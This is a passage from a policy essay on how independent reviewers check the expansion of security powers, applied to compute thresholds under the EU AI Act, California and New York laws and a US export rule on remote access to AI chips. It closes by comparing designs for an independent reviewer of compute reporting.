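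The Court would very likely have reached the same result without the evaluation. The Irish case had begun before the Commission reported, and constitutional courts in Romania, Germany and the Czech Republic had already struck down the national laws implementing the directive.

In 2011 the Commission evaluated the directive it had proposed in 2005. It deserves credit for publishing evidence that made its own law look bad, including tables of each country's purposes for retaining data and rules on access, but it then proposed no amendment. Parliament and the Council could ask for one, but only the Commission could formally propose it. The Commission may have held back because governments that valued the data would have resisted tighter limits in the Council. Article 14 required only a report, so the Commission broke no legal duty by leaving the directive as it was. The Commission also proposed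 the EU's AI Act and has the duty to review it.

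## Whether reviewers restrain powers or legitimize them

The European Commission's 2011 report on data retention showed how far national laws had gone beyond serious crime, but it also called retention "a valuable tool", so critics and supporters could both quote it. Some scholars think reviewers restrain powers, leading officials to use them less or legislatures to narrow them, while others think reviewers mostly legitimize powers or change only the details. Several of the main contributors to this debate had worked inside the system they were judging.

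### The case for restraint

David Anderson (2014), then Britain's Independent Reviewer, argued in *The Independent Review of Terrorism Laws* that the office works because it combines independence, access to secrets and prompt publication. Because the reviewer has seen the intelligence, ministers can't tell him, as they can an ordinary critic, that he would think differently if he had.

One of his examples concerned a 2011 plan to let judges in civil cases hear secret evidence that one side could not see. The government told a parliamentary committee that some cases could not be tried fairly in any other way, and the committee could not check this. Anderson told the committee that his own briefings had been too limited for him to form a view. Officials then gave him all the secret material in seven cases. He concluded that a small number of cases justified the procedure, but he wanted judges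 to decide when to use it. Parliament eventually changed the bill to give judges that decision. MPs and peers referred to his evidence 87 times, about half the time on classified matters. The procedure became law with his qualified support, in a narrower form than ministers had proposed.

Anderson warned against judging a reviewer by the number of recommendations that ministers accept. He made some fully expecting ministers to reject them, and the government sometimes did more in private than it admitted. The largest changes of his time came between 2010 and 2012, when the coalition government halved the maximum period of detention before charge to 14 days, replaced control orders with lighter restrictions and ended section 44 searches. Anderson thought the law was responding "not to the strictures of reviewers but to the popular will".

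Jack Goldsmith, who ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under George W. Bush, argued more broadly in *Power and Constraint* (2012) that courts, Congress, journalists, inspectors general and campaigners had strengthened the presidency after 2001 by disciplining it. He reasoned that policies that had survived their scrutiny were easier to defend, so restraint produced legitimacy and the country benefited from both.

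That depends on watchers whom the president does not control. *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, from Executive Functions, a newsletter that Goldsmith co-writes, calls the common view that Trump has brought inspectors general under his control "largely, but not entirely, correct" and blames Congress for much of the problem. In 2026 the campaign group Public Citizen reported that the inspector general for Homeland Security had warned Congress that the department had systematically obstructed the office's work and had revoked or denied access to at least eight databases. Such a complaint at least alerts Congress, but an inspector general who quietly accepts these limits may go on issuing reassuring reports based on incomplete records.

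### The case for legitimation or limited effect

*Protecting Rights from Within* (2013), by Stanford law professor Shirin Sinnar, examines five inspector general reviews of American security practices. Sinnar found that the best of them exposed illegal conduct that had escaped the courts, but even these largely failed to produce remedies for victims, consequences for senior officials or significant new limits on agencies' discretion. A shorter version, *Inspectors General and National Security Oversight* (2012), describes what followed a 2004 report on CIA interrogations. The report apparently helped persuade Justice Department lawyers to withdraw their legal support for harsh methods, but their office approved harsh methods again under new leadership. In 2007 the CIA opened an investigation into its own inspector general.

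Sinnar (2015), in *Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive*, compared advisers who work inside an agency with external reviewers who publish. She argued that advisers keep their influence by being good colleagues, so they can adjust a policy but seldom overturn it. External reviewers can supply facts to Congress, courts and campaigners, who then put pressure on the agency. She called this "rights by disruption". It is difficult to both advise an agency and criticise it publicly. The chair of the US privacy board, David Medine, worried that its critical report on telephone records would make intelligence agencies less receptive to its advice. Jonathan Hall faced the same difficulty when he advised ministers on new powers that he might later have to criticise.

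Margo Schlanger, who once led the civil rights office at Homeland Security, criticized a whole style of oversight in *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap* (2014). She described a system in which rules have the status of law, courts enforce some of them, and lawyers gain much of the influence. Officials then ask whether they can lawfully do something but not whether they should. In Just Security's *The Problem With Legalism in the Surveillance State*, she argued that defenders of surveillance cite court supervision as proof that a programme is appropriate as well as legal, which makes political change harder. Compliance work also takes up attention. Of more than a dozen offices that dealt with compliance or civil liberties at the National Security Agency, she counted only two that considered policy, and one of those was the privacy board. When the board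 declined to call section 702 surveillance illegal in 2014, she wrote, its report "found little traction".

Schlanger thought oversight was real, since oversight that achieved nothing could not make anything legitimate. Jennifer Granick, a surveillance lawyer who replied to her in Just Security, suspected that legalism was only a "smokescreen" for an agency that had not followed the rules. Schlanger's criticism applies best to compliance audits such as Glenn Fine's, which left the legal test for National Security Letters alone. It applies less well to Australia's monitor, whose job is to ask whether a power should exist. But Australian governments kept control orders after Bret Walker told them the country did not need such orders, so reviewing the need for a power did not give him more influence over whether it was kept.

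*Accountability and Review in the Counter-Terrorist State* (Blackbourn, de Londras and Morgan, 2019) draws on interviews with policymakers, practitioners and campaigners in Britain. It describes review as "quite effective" at holding government to account, but vulnerable to "cynical deployment by government", because ministers largely control whether a review happens, what it may cover and what becomes of it. Reviewers concentrate on whether measures are lawful and work operationally, and pay less attention to their effects on society. The University of Birmingham's extract from the book, *Problematising Counter-Terrorism Review*, adds that Parliament is a weak check because the main parties agree on the basics. Interviews are good evidence of how the system works, but they cannot measure how much a review changed.

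### The legitimation argument in three steps

The argument that review helps powers survive has three steps:

1. A review reassures legislators, judges or the public.
2. Their reassurance lowers opposition to the power.
3. With less opposition, the power lasts longer or grows.

Reassurance was an official aim of British review from 1977, and reviewers have shared it. When Anderson asked Parliament to reconsider the definition of terrorism in 2014, one of his aims was to "cement public support for special powers", according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. Surveys taken before and after a report could show whether reviews make people more willing to accept a power, as could legislators or judges who cite a review as their reason for accepting one. Reviews won't have this effect if they alarm their readers or nobody notices them. There is good evidence from judges that they do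 have it. In 2011 a judge refused to let a traveller challenge the power to question people at ports without suspicion, partly because Lord Carlile's annual reports had confirmed the need for it. Anderson cited the case to show that review can be a searchlight but also "a veil".

That refusal also supports the second step, because it stopped a legal challenge. A fuller test would compare the number of lawsuits and hostile amendments against similar powers with and without a reviewer. The step would fail if opponents gained as much from reviews as officials did, and opponents often gain a great deal. Carlile's reports on section 44 helped the government in the House of Lords and later helped the claimants in Strasbourg. Sinnar's 2015 article describes how American courts relied on an inspector general's criticism of terrorist watchlists when allowing people to challenge their place on the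 no-fly list. The challengers won, and the government agreed to devise a fairer procedure.

The third step has the least support. Confirming it would require evidence that reviewed powers outlast comparable powers that nobody reviews. Britain offered a possible comparison in 2014, when the Independent Reviewer covered the Terrorism Act 2000 but not the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008. A reviewer's approval has also failed to protect several powers. Carlile gave qualified support to letting police question terrorism suspects for up to 90 days before charge, which Parliament voted down, and to detaining foreign suspects indefinitely, which the House of Lords declared incompatible with human rights. Section 702 is a better example for the sceptics, since Congress renewed and widened it after the privacy board had called it valuable, but the White House and the intelligence agencies were also pressing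 for renewal.

A reviewer can also reduce the misuse of a power and strengthen the power at the same time. Trevor Morrison, a legal scholar whom Sinnar cites, observed that government lawyers can make a decision legitimate only if their office is able to say no. A reviewer's approval likewise carries weight because he sometimes withholds it. Fine's audits ended the FBI's exigent letters and left National Security Letters with better procedures, which probably made that power easier to defend.

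### The eight cases compared

The last column of the table shows what happened to each expansion, regardless of who was responsible for the outcome. "Exposed only" means that the expansion remains in place and the reviewer made no formal recommendation to undo it. "Ignored" means that a reviewer called for a change that was not made.

| Case | Route of expansion | Check | What the check exposed | What changed | What else pushed the same way | Outcome |
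|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 44 searches, UK | Drift, some repurposing | Standing reviewer | Mass searches that led to no terrorism convictions | A much narrower power replaced it | Strasbourg ruling, new government, police review | Reversed |
| Terrorism definition and Palestine Action, UK | Repurposing, if it counts as creep | Standing reviewer | "Serious" property damage has no settled meaning | Nothing yet | Court challenge, still undecided | Exposed only |
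| Bulk telephone records, US | Repurposing | Oversight board | No concrete difference to the cases examined | Bulk collection ended | Leak, court ruling, expiry date, president's support | Reversed |
| Section 702, US | Repurposing, then amendment | Oversight board | Little evidence that searches for Americans were valuable | Tighter search rules, but more companies have to help | Expiry date, reformers in Congress | Widened |
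| National Security Letters, US | Amendment, then informal practice | Inspector general | Far more violations than the FBI had reported | Exigent letters banned, legal test kept | Pressure from Congress, which had ordered the audit | Narrowed |
| Encryption law, Australia | Amendment | Standing reviewer | No independent approval of compulsory notices | Nothing on that point | Industry, lawyers, an opposition promise | Ignored |
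| Post-implementation reviews, UK | Seldom examined | Statutory review clause | Rules that needed amending | Fewer overdue reviews, but many amendments not pursued | Publicity about late reviews | Ignored |
| Data Retention Directive, EU | Repurposing, arguably | Statutory review clause | Most countries allowed uses beyond serious crime | The EU's Court of Justice annulled the directive | Lawsuits, national court rulings | Reversed |

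Some labels are debatable. The terrorism definition would count as ignored if judged on a different recommendation. In 2007 Carlile recommended limiting the definition to acts intended to coerce, compel or intimidate a government or part of the public. The Home Secretary did not act on this, and Anderson repeated the recommendation seven years later, according to a press release from the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (2014). Changes to Section 702 tightened the limits on FBI staff searching the data but widened the range of companies that have to help, and the second change was larger.

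Three of the eight expansions ended, each after a court ruled against the power. Reviewers made little difference to the data retention ruling, supplied useful evidence against section 44, and were one of several influences on the end of bulk telephone collection. A reviewer ended the FBI's use of exigent letters without help from a court, but the practice was plainly unlawful and the FBI did not need it.

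### Limits of the comparison

Detailed accounts of these cases usually appeared after something had gone wrong. A power that officials use sparingly causes no scandal and leaves little to study, so the well-known cases probably make review look less effective than it is. They may also exaggerate its influence, because they leave out reviews that nobody read.

Eight cases are also too few to separate the causes. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and those that favour change tend to occur together. For example, the leak about telephone records led to the court cases and the board's inquiry, and made the expiry date matter.

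Nobody can observe what would have happened without the reviewer, though comparisons within a case help a little. Scotland and London had the same section 44 and the same reviewer, but Scottish police never authorised the searches, so the reviewer cannot explain the difference. Timing helps less when several pressures coincide. Anderson credited the police with eventually responding to Carlile's criticism, but the Strasbourg case was also pending when they did.

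### The problem of proving deterrence

Review may do most of its good when officials drop a plan because they expect someone to examine it, and dropped plans seldom become public. In 2006 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, asked for views on reviewing Acts of Parliament after they pass. Its *Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (2006) reports that many people thought the prospect of review would improve how officials drafted and carried out a law. Opponents replied that drafters already tried to think about a law's effects, and neither side had measurements to support its view.

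In April 2026 Hall provided some evidence from inside government, writing that police and ministers used terrorism powers knowing that the powers "could unravel if abused", and that caution about legal risk tempered their enthusiasm. But they knew he was the reviewer, so he may have seen them at their most careful.

Official figures can show misuse rising when it is falling. Recorded misuse equals actual misuse multiplied by the share that is detected. If an agency commits 100 violations a year and detects 2 percent of them, it records two. Suppose a new auditor halves the violations and raises detection to 40 percent. The agency then commits 50 violations a year and records 20, ten times as many as before.

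The best evidence of deterrence comes from the exigent letters. Sinnar's 2012 article notes that the FBI's use of them fell sharply once people knew that the inspector general was investigating, before he had published anything. But the FBI had already used them for more than three years, and the Justice Department had had an inspector general since 1988, so the office's existence alone had not prevented the practice. A stronger test would be to announce audits at randomly chosen field offices and later check every office's files by the same method. If the chosen offices broke fewer rules, the expectation of an audit would be the likely reason.

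Private influence is just as hard to measure. Anderson commented on draft codes of practice and talked to ministers about clauses they were considering, but could not disclose the results. The influence of advisers inside American agencies is even harder to track, because freedom of information law exempts internal deliberations. Sinnar admits that this complicates her comparison, since the successes of reviewers who publish are easier to see.

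### Conditions that go with real change

Court rulings are the check most closely associated with reversal. Judges can compel what a reviewer can only request, but they need facts. Hall wrote in 2026 that courts only lightly question the factual basis of the government's national security assessments, which makes a reviewer with access to the evidence more valuable. Reviewer and court worked well together when an inspector general sampled 29 FBI surveillance applications and found that the supporting file for each was either missing or showed apparent errors. According to Just Security, the surveillance court ordered the government to provide more information on the 29 applications and assess how serious the problems were. Thirty-four earlier accuracy reviews by the FBI and the Justice Department had also found problems, but the FBI had not used them to assess its compliance. A ruling does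 not determine what the government does next, however. After the House of Lords condemned indefinite detention in 2004, the government created control orders.

Expiry dates have a weaker record. Britain's Parliament regularly debated renewing its temporary terrorism laws, but Anderson notes that the debates never led to repeal. Carlile called them "a bit of a fiction". A deadline has more force when missing it ends the power, as happened with the collection of American telephone records in 2015 but not with section 702 in 2026. A renewal bill also gives the government a chance to ask for more power, as it did with section 702 in 2024.

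Leaks and other sudden revelations can make politicians act on advice they already have. In 2011 and 2012, Anderson recommended a public review of the port powers, and the government eventually held a consultation on a few limited changes. Then in August 2013, police at Heathrow used the powers to detain David Miranda, whom they suspected of carrying documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Broadcasters asked Anderson to explain the law 16 times in one day, parliamentary committees took up the larger issues, and a series of new amendments followed. Legislatures cannot plan such events, but Sinnar suggests protecting whistleblowers and limiting unnecessary secrecy.

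None of the eight cases properly tests a legal duty on ministers to reply by a fixed date. British replies have varied widely without one. Rudd's *Review of Terrorism Legislation* (2016), her reply as Home Secretary, came almost 14 months after Parliament received the report it answered. The Treasury replied to Anderson within weeks and, in his first term, adopted all 12 of his recommendations on freezing terrorist assets. Those recommendations were technical and attracted little attention, which may explain the speed as much as the department does. The American system comes closest to a duty to reply, because managers must answer an inspector general's recommendations and auditors return to check. Under that system, the FBI and the Justice Department completed most of the recommendations on National Security Letters.

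A review's effect also depends on its timing and on how much change it proposes. Blackbourn and colleagues found that an early review may lack evidence, while a late one may examine a measure too embedded to change. They also found that governments tend to ignore calls for wholesale change. The Australian monitor's proposals to repeal major powers fit that pattern. But modest proposals can fail too. Carlile asked only for fewer searches, and the police increased them for several years.

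Published numbers help everyone else use a reviewer's work. Lord Shackleton's 1978 report led the government to publish quarterly statistics on terrorism powers. Anderson considered these statistics crucial for every later reviewer, and Hall calls such figures "the lifeblood" of his reports. The number of section 44 searches helped persuade the Strasbourg judges that officers had too much discretion. But the figures have to measure the kind of expansion people fear. Europe's data retention statistics did not, because they didn't record which crimes the police were investigating.

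## Review provisions already written into compute rules

Most rules on computing power are too new to have reached their first review. The four that matter most in December 2026 are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an American export rule on remote access to advanced chips. The table shows what triggers each rule and how lawmakers provided for its review.

| Rule | Trigger | What companies must report | Who reviews the rule, and when | Who gets the review | Could it narrow the rule? |
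|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP of training compute | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks, and later any serious incidents | The Commission, by August 2029 and then every four years | Parliament, the Council and the public | Yes, and the Commission can also raise the threshold itself |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations of training compute, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety incidents, usually within 15 days | The state's Department of Technology, every year from 1 January 2027 | The state legislature | Yes, if the legislature acts |
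| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Close to California's | Safety incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, every year | The public | Possibly, but the office would be judging its own work |
| US remote access rule | A data centre abroad supplies significant compute to companies based in China and certain other places | Licence applications, and reports on some exports to American companies | No review date in the official summary, only public comments until 19 January 2027 | Comments go to the agency | Yes, if the agency chooses to revise it |

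### The EU's AI Act

A developer whose model exceeds the threshold in Article 51 of the AI Act can argue that the model is an exception to the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to keep up with the state of the art. It could lower the threshold as algorithms improve or raise it as ordinary models grow.

Parliament and the Council can each block a change by objecting to the delegated act that makes it. The final text of the 2026 amendments (Council of the EU, 2026) gives them three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

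The power lasts for five years from August 2024, and the Commission must report on it at least nine months before it ends, or by about November 2028. It then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. Under a sunset clause, the power would instead expire unless legislators renewed it. The deadline for objecting falls about three months before the Commission has to publish its first full evaluation of the Act, so legislators may have to decide whether to object before they see the evaluation.

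Article 112 contains the evaluation duties, and several of the narrower ones lean towards expanding regulation. By August 2028 the Commission must consider whether the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, needs more powers and resources. It must also assess whether to adopt further measures on energy-efficient model development, including binding ones, although energy use has little to do with systemic risk. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, includes a further duty to develop a method for adding new systems to the lists of prohibited, high-risk and specially labelled AI, but that paragraph does not mention removing them. The Commission may still propose any amendment, including one that narrows the Act.

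The Act's scientific panel of independent experts has a similarly one-sided role. The panel can alert the AI Office when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions in Article 51. Article 90, which provides for these alerts, has no equivalent for a harmless model caught by the threshold, so the developer has to argue for the model's harmlessness itself. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, which gives the panel better access to evidence than most outside experts have.

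The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, apparently did not change the compute threshold. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the new law, lists 11 changes and notes that none rolled back anything already in force, and the threshold had applied since August 2025. The amendments also did not change Article 112.

But it gave the AI Office a larger role. The Office became solely responsible for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Its staff may enter business premises, copy records and question employees when investigating those systems. Legislators made these changes openly, but three years before the first full evaluation was due.

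The omnibus also guards against repurposing by providing that information the Office collects under its new investigative powers "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation". This limit does not cover the notices and technical documents that developers supply about their models. Those fall under the Act's general confidentiality rules.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, sets its compute threshold at ten times the EU's and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

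California has the best review duty of the four. Every year its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the Act's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether the definitions still describe models and companies at the frontier, which is close to a direct test for drift. If training compute keeps growing, an honest answer will usually be to raise the threshold. The department must also consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

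The yearly timetable also suits the speed at which compute grows. At its recent pace, frontier training compute will grow fourfold between two Californian reports and 256-fold between two of the EU's four-yearly evaluations. The weakness is that the department can only make recommendations, and SB 53 does not oblige the legislature to reply to them. The experience of Australia's monitor shows how easily a government can ignore advice when it has no duty to respond.

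Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers and publish an annual report. Because the office will also apply the law, its report will probably resemble a British department's review of its own regulations. The report could still be valuable if it includes figures that others can use.

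### The American rule on remote access

The American rule counts computing capacity instead of the total computation used to train a model. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that supplies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The rule adds together the capacity of linked data centres. A data centre that later starts serving such customers also needs a licence, and those that already served them have 90 days to get one.

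Total processing performance multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. At the 16-bit precision common in AI training, 12 million units equal 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. A cluster of that size would take about five months at full speed to perform 10^25 operations, and more than four years to perform 10^26. The rule therefore applies to customers who rent far less computing power than frontier developers use.

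As chips improve, it also takes fewer of them to reach this threshold. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022, add up to 12 million units, but it takes only about 330 of the later B200s. Unless the agency raises the threshold, it will therefore apply to clusters with fewer and fewer chips. But raising it in line with chip speeds would exempt some clusters that can do just as much damage as the larger clusters of older chips it covers now.

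The Bureau of Industry and Security can still revise the rule in response to comments if it chooses to, but it may know less than usual about the reasons behind the rule. The press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written. Anyone who later compares the rule with its original purpose will need the papers of all three bodies.

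Morrison Foerster also warns that the rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of Chinese companies' earlier remote use of data centres. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the bureau reaffirmed in 2014 its 2009 advice exempting cloud computing. Officials may now take a different view of what companies did in reliance on that advice.

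Congress had been working on the same problem. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a summary by the data-centre contractor Introl. A statute would have given legislators a chance to attach a review clause or an expiry date, which an agency has little reason to add when it extends its own controls.

### Earlier American rules

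President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they used mainly biological data. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau finalized the proposal.

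A week before that, the bureau had issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, and to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in the same document that introduced the controls on remote access.

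These are the clearest cases so far of compute rules being cut back, and no reviewer was involved. A new president disagreed with his predecessor, and industry and allied governments had protested against the Diffusion Rule. Such reversals depend on who wins an election, and they can remove a useful reporting duty as easily as an excessive one.

The proposal that cloud providers identify their foreign customers apparently never became final either, but a January 2026 rule on chip licences used a similar idea. The Bureau of Industry and Security required applicants to show that the buyer would screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Applicants also had to list remote users located in Macau or any of seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran, or owned by companies from those places. Identity checks first meant to catch foreign hackers had become a condition of some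 chip exports. The newer checks cover fewer providers than the 2024 proposal would have, so the main change was in their purpose rather than their reach.

### Where the rules could expand

The next table separates expansion that has happened from expansion that the present texts would allow.

| Form of expansion | Already happened | Only possible so far |
|---|---|---|
| Lower thresholds | None of the four rules has lowered its number, though fixed numbers drift | The Commission could lower the EU's threshold by delegated act, while California would need new legislation |
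| More customers and countries | American controls now cover cloud customers as well as chip buyers, and five more countries need licences for advanced chips | The Commerce Secretary can add further countries |
| Inference as well as training | The American rule covers computing power for running models | The EU and the two states could add inference to thresholds that now count only training |
| Stronger enforcement | The EU's AI Office gained responsibility for more AI systems, with powers of inspection | A separate EU agency, which the Commission must consider by 2031 |
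| New purposes | American customer checks moved from catching hackers to controlling chip exports | Binding EU measures on the energy efficiency of models |
| Sharing reports | Other American agencies help to judge licence applications that list remote users | Police, tax or immigration agencies could seek the same records |

The expansion with the strongest case is to count inference, the compute a model uses while it is running, because training compute alone has become a weaker guide to capability. But ordinary customers also buy inference, so a threshold that counted it could cover hospitals, banks and online shops that have never trained a large model. The Bureau of Industry and Security recognised part of this problem when it exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, saying they did not pose the same threat to national security. Other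 industries will request similar exemptions, and the bureau's answers will determine how far the rule reaches.

The five additional countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau saw a high risk that buyers would pass chips on. The Commerce Secretary can extend the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. The bureau has also said it may respond with import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, which would extend an export rule into general trade policy.

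There is no public evidence that anyone has used compute reports for policing, tax or immigration. The risk is still real, because a list of who rents computing power, where they are and who owns them would interest all three kinds of agency. Six EU countries gave tax or customs authorities access to phone records that companies had stored for use against serious crime. California's law already lets officials pass incident reports to the federal government and to appropriate state agencies, after considering trade secrets, public safety and security, and it does not restrict what the recipients may then do with them. But incident reports mostly concern models, not customers, so the American lists of remote users are more sensitive.

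### Reviewers outside the body that runs the rule

Only California assigns the review to a body that doesn't run the rule. The Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports, the Attorney General enforces the law, and the Department of Technology reviews the definitions. That separation should help, because the department has no enforcement record to defend. But the department is part of the state's executive branch and has no protection such as a fixed term for its head. None of the four rules appears to provide for a reviewer who is outside the executive, has a right to see confidential reports, and must assess whether the rule has expanded beyond its purpose.

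In the EU, only the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and it also evaluates the Act, much as it evaluated the Data Retention Directive it had proposed. It can consult outsiders through the Act's Advisory Forum and scientific panel. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Forum met for the second time on 16 November and elected one chair for commercial interests and another for non-commercial ones. AI Office staff briefed its members on enforcement and on advances in AI, and the chair of the scientific panel also took part. Both groups could comment usefully on the threshold, but neither is specifically required to publish regular assessments of it.

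Article 112 requires the Commission, when it evaluates the Act, to take into account the findings of Parliament, the Council and "other relevant bodies or sources". Parliament could therefore commission its own review of the threshold before the 2029 deadline without changing the law, and the Commission would have to consider it.

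## Designing an independent reviewer for compute reporting and cloud oversight

Legislatures that want an independent reviewer for their compute rules will have to create one. The reviewer would work with two very different sets of records. One is frontier developers' reports on their training runs, which perhaps a dozen companies would file under any one rule. The other is cloud providers' records of their customers, who could number in the tens of thousands.

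*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), an early proposal by Lennart Heim and colleagues, treats cloud providers as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. It discusses how providers could keep records, verify customers' identities, classify workloads (as training or ordinary use of a model, for instance) and account for the compute each customer uses. American officials have since adopted parts of this approach. A January 2026 rule, for example, makes some chip exporters list remote users. A reviewer would have to find out who reads such records and where the records are sent next.

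### Where to put the office in the United States

Congress could assign the review to a board in the executive branch, an inspector general, or one of its own agencies, such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

A board brings together people with different politics, and its members can publish dissents. The privacy board also judged whether programmes across several agencies worked. But President Trump silenced it by dismissing three members, and the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves it uncertain whether Congress could protect members from dismissal even on a board that only writes reports.

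The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could limit a president's control of commissions by requiring a supermajority vote before they act. This would force the president's party on a regulatory commission to win over at least one member from the other side, but in a watchdog it would let a minority block a critical report. A board that reviewed compute rules would need to let even a single remaining member publish.

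The Commerce Department's inspector general can already audit the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) explains that inspectors general can read their department's records directly and subpoena documents. The head of a department cannot block an audit, apart from some national security exceptions. Even so, Commerce officials once threatened to withhold records from their inspector general. Congress made them comply by using the funding of the department's top lawyer as leverage, according to Just Security's *Should Inspectors General be Moved to the Legislative Branch?*

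However, an inspector general normally covers only one department. The Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule on remote access to chips. The Commerce Department might also pass customer records to tax or immigration agencies, where its inspector general could not track them. Congress has sometimes created special inspectors general to oversee one programme across several agencies, as it did for the reconstruction of Afghanistan, but these offices were temporary and none is operating now.

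Inspectors general are also easy to remove. In June 2025 the acting inspector general at the Education Department told Congress that officials had refused or delayed her requests for documents, and Just Security notes that Trump replaced her less than two weeks later. The Congressional Research Service cites an early analysis that found some inspectors general published far fewer reports than usual in the first half of fiscal year 2026, after staff and budget cuts.

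GAO works for Congress and has about 3,000 employees. It takes on work when a committee asks or a law requires it, according to GAO's *Acting U.S. Comptroller General*, so Congress could order a compute review every year. Its study of cash reports shows that it can measure how the effect of a fixed threshold changes over time. GAO's head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term. Because only Congress can remove the comptroller general, the Supreme Court held in 1986 that the comptroller general may not exercise executive powers. A reviewer who only reports does not need those powers. However, GAO must ask agencies for records that an inspector general could look up directly.

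GAO's weak point is how its head is appointed. A commission of congressional leaders is supposed to recommend at least three candidates, and the president chooses one of them for the Senate to confirm. The R Street Institute's *It's Time to Reform the Appointment Process* argues that it is inappropriate for the president to help choose the head of a body that audits the executive branch for Congress.

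In November 2026 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a senior official in the White House budget office, to head GAO, after Republicans skipped the commission's deliberations. Krawzak (2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*) reports that GAO had repeatedly accused the administration of unlawfully withholding money that Congress had approved. The administration dismissed these opinions, arguing that GAO has no authority over the executive branch. By 1 December a Senate committee had advanced the nomination, but Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, was keeping it out of a group vote on several nominees (Heckman, 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*).

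A long term protects bad appointees as well as good ones. CREW's *The changing of GAO’s guard* explains that Congress can remove a comptroller general only by impeachment or by passing a joint resolution for cause. A president can veto a joint resolution, so removing one of his allies might take two-thirds of both houses. In September 2026, a coalition of groups from across the political spectrum proposed that Congress make the appointment itself (Newhouse 2026, *Congress — not the president — should appoint the next GAO head*).

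| | Executive board | Inspector general | GAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the head or members | The President, possibly with limits if the board only advises | The President, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and reasons | Congress |
| Access to records | Whatever its statute allows | Direct, with power to subpoena documents | By request to the agency |
| Reach | Any agency its statute names | Normally one department | Agencies across the government |
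| Main weakness | A president can empty it | It cannot follow records to other departments | A president nominates its head |

GAO is still the best of the three. Congress should write the review's questions and deadlines into the law so that less depends on who runs the office. The Commerce Department's inspector general could then audit individual records and send the results to both GAO and Congress. If either office lacked a leader or was too friendly to the administration, the other could still report.

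### Britain and the EU

If Britain adopted a compute rule, it could appoint a standing reviewer or use the National Audit Office, which audits the government on Parliament's behalf. A standing reviewer is cheap and can consider whether a power is needed at all. But Britain's reviewer of terrorism law depends on ministers for his appointment and on custom for his access to secrets, and the post has stood empty for more than six months.

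The head of the National Audit Office is better protected. The House of Commons approves his appointment, he serves a single ten-year term, and the law gives him a right to see documents. But the National Audit Act 1983 does not entitle him to question the merits of a department's policy objectives. He could report that officials were careless with cloud customers' records, but not that the policy of collecting them was mistaken.

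Britain would therefore do better with a standing reviewer who has an auditor's protections. A parliamentary committee should approve the appointment. The reviewer should serve one fixed term, because someone hoping for reappointment has a reason to please ministers. A deputy should take over automatically if the post falls vacant.

The European Court of Auditors is independent of the European Commission, and its 2018 study of review clauses showed that it can criticise how the Commission evaluates laws. But it mainly audits the EU's finances and examines any one subject only occasionally. A threshold that can become outdated within two years needs closer attention. The European Parliament could elect a standing reviewer, as it already elects the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

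Creating that post would probably require a law that only the Commission can propose, and the Commission would be inviting scrutiny of its own work. Until then, anyone who reviewed the AI Act's threshold for Parliament would have to rely on public information and voluntary help, because the Act gives outside reviewers no right to read developers' confidential notices.

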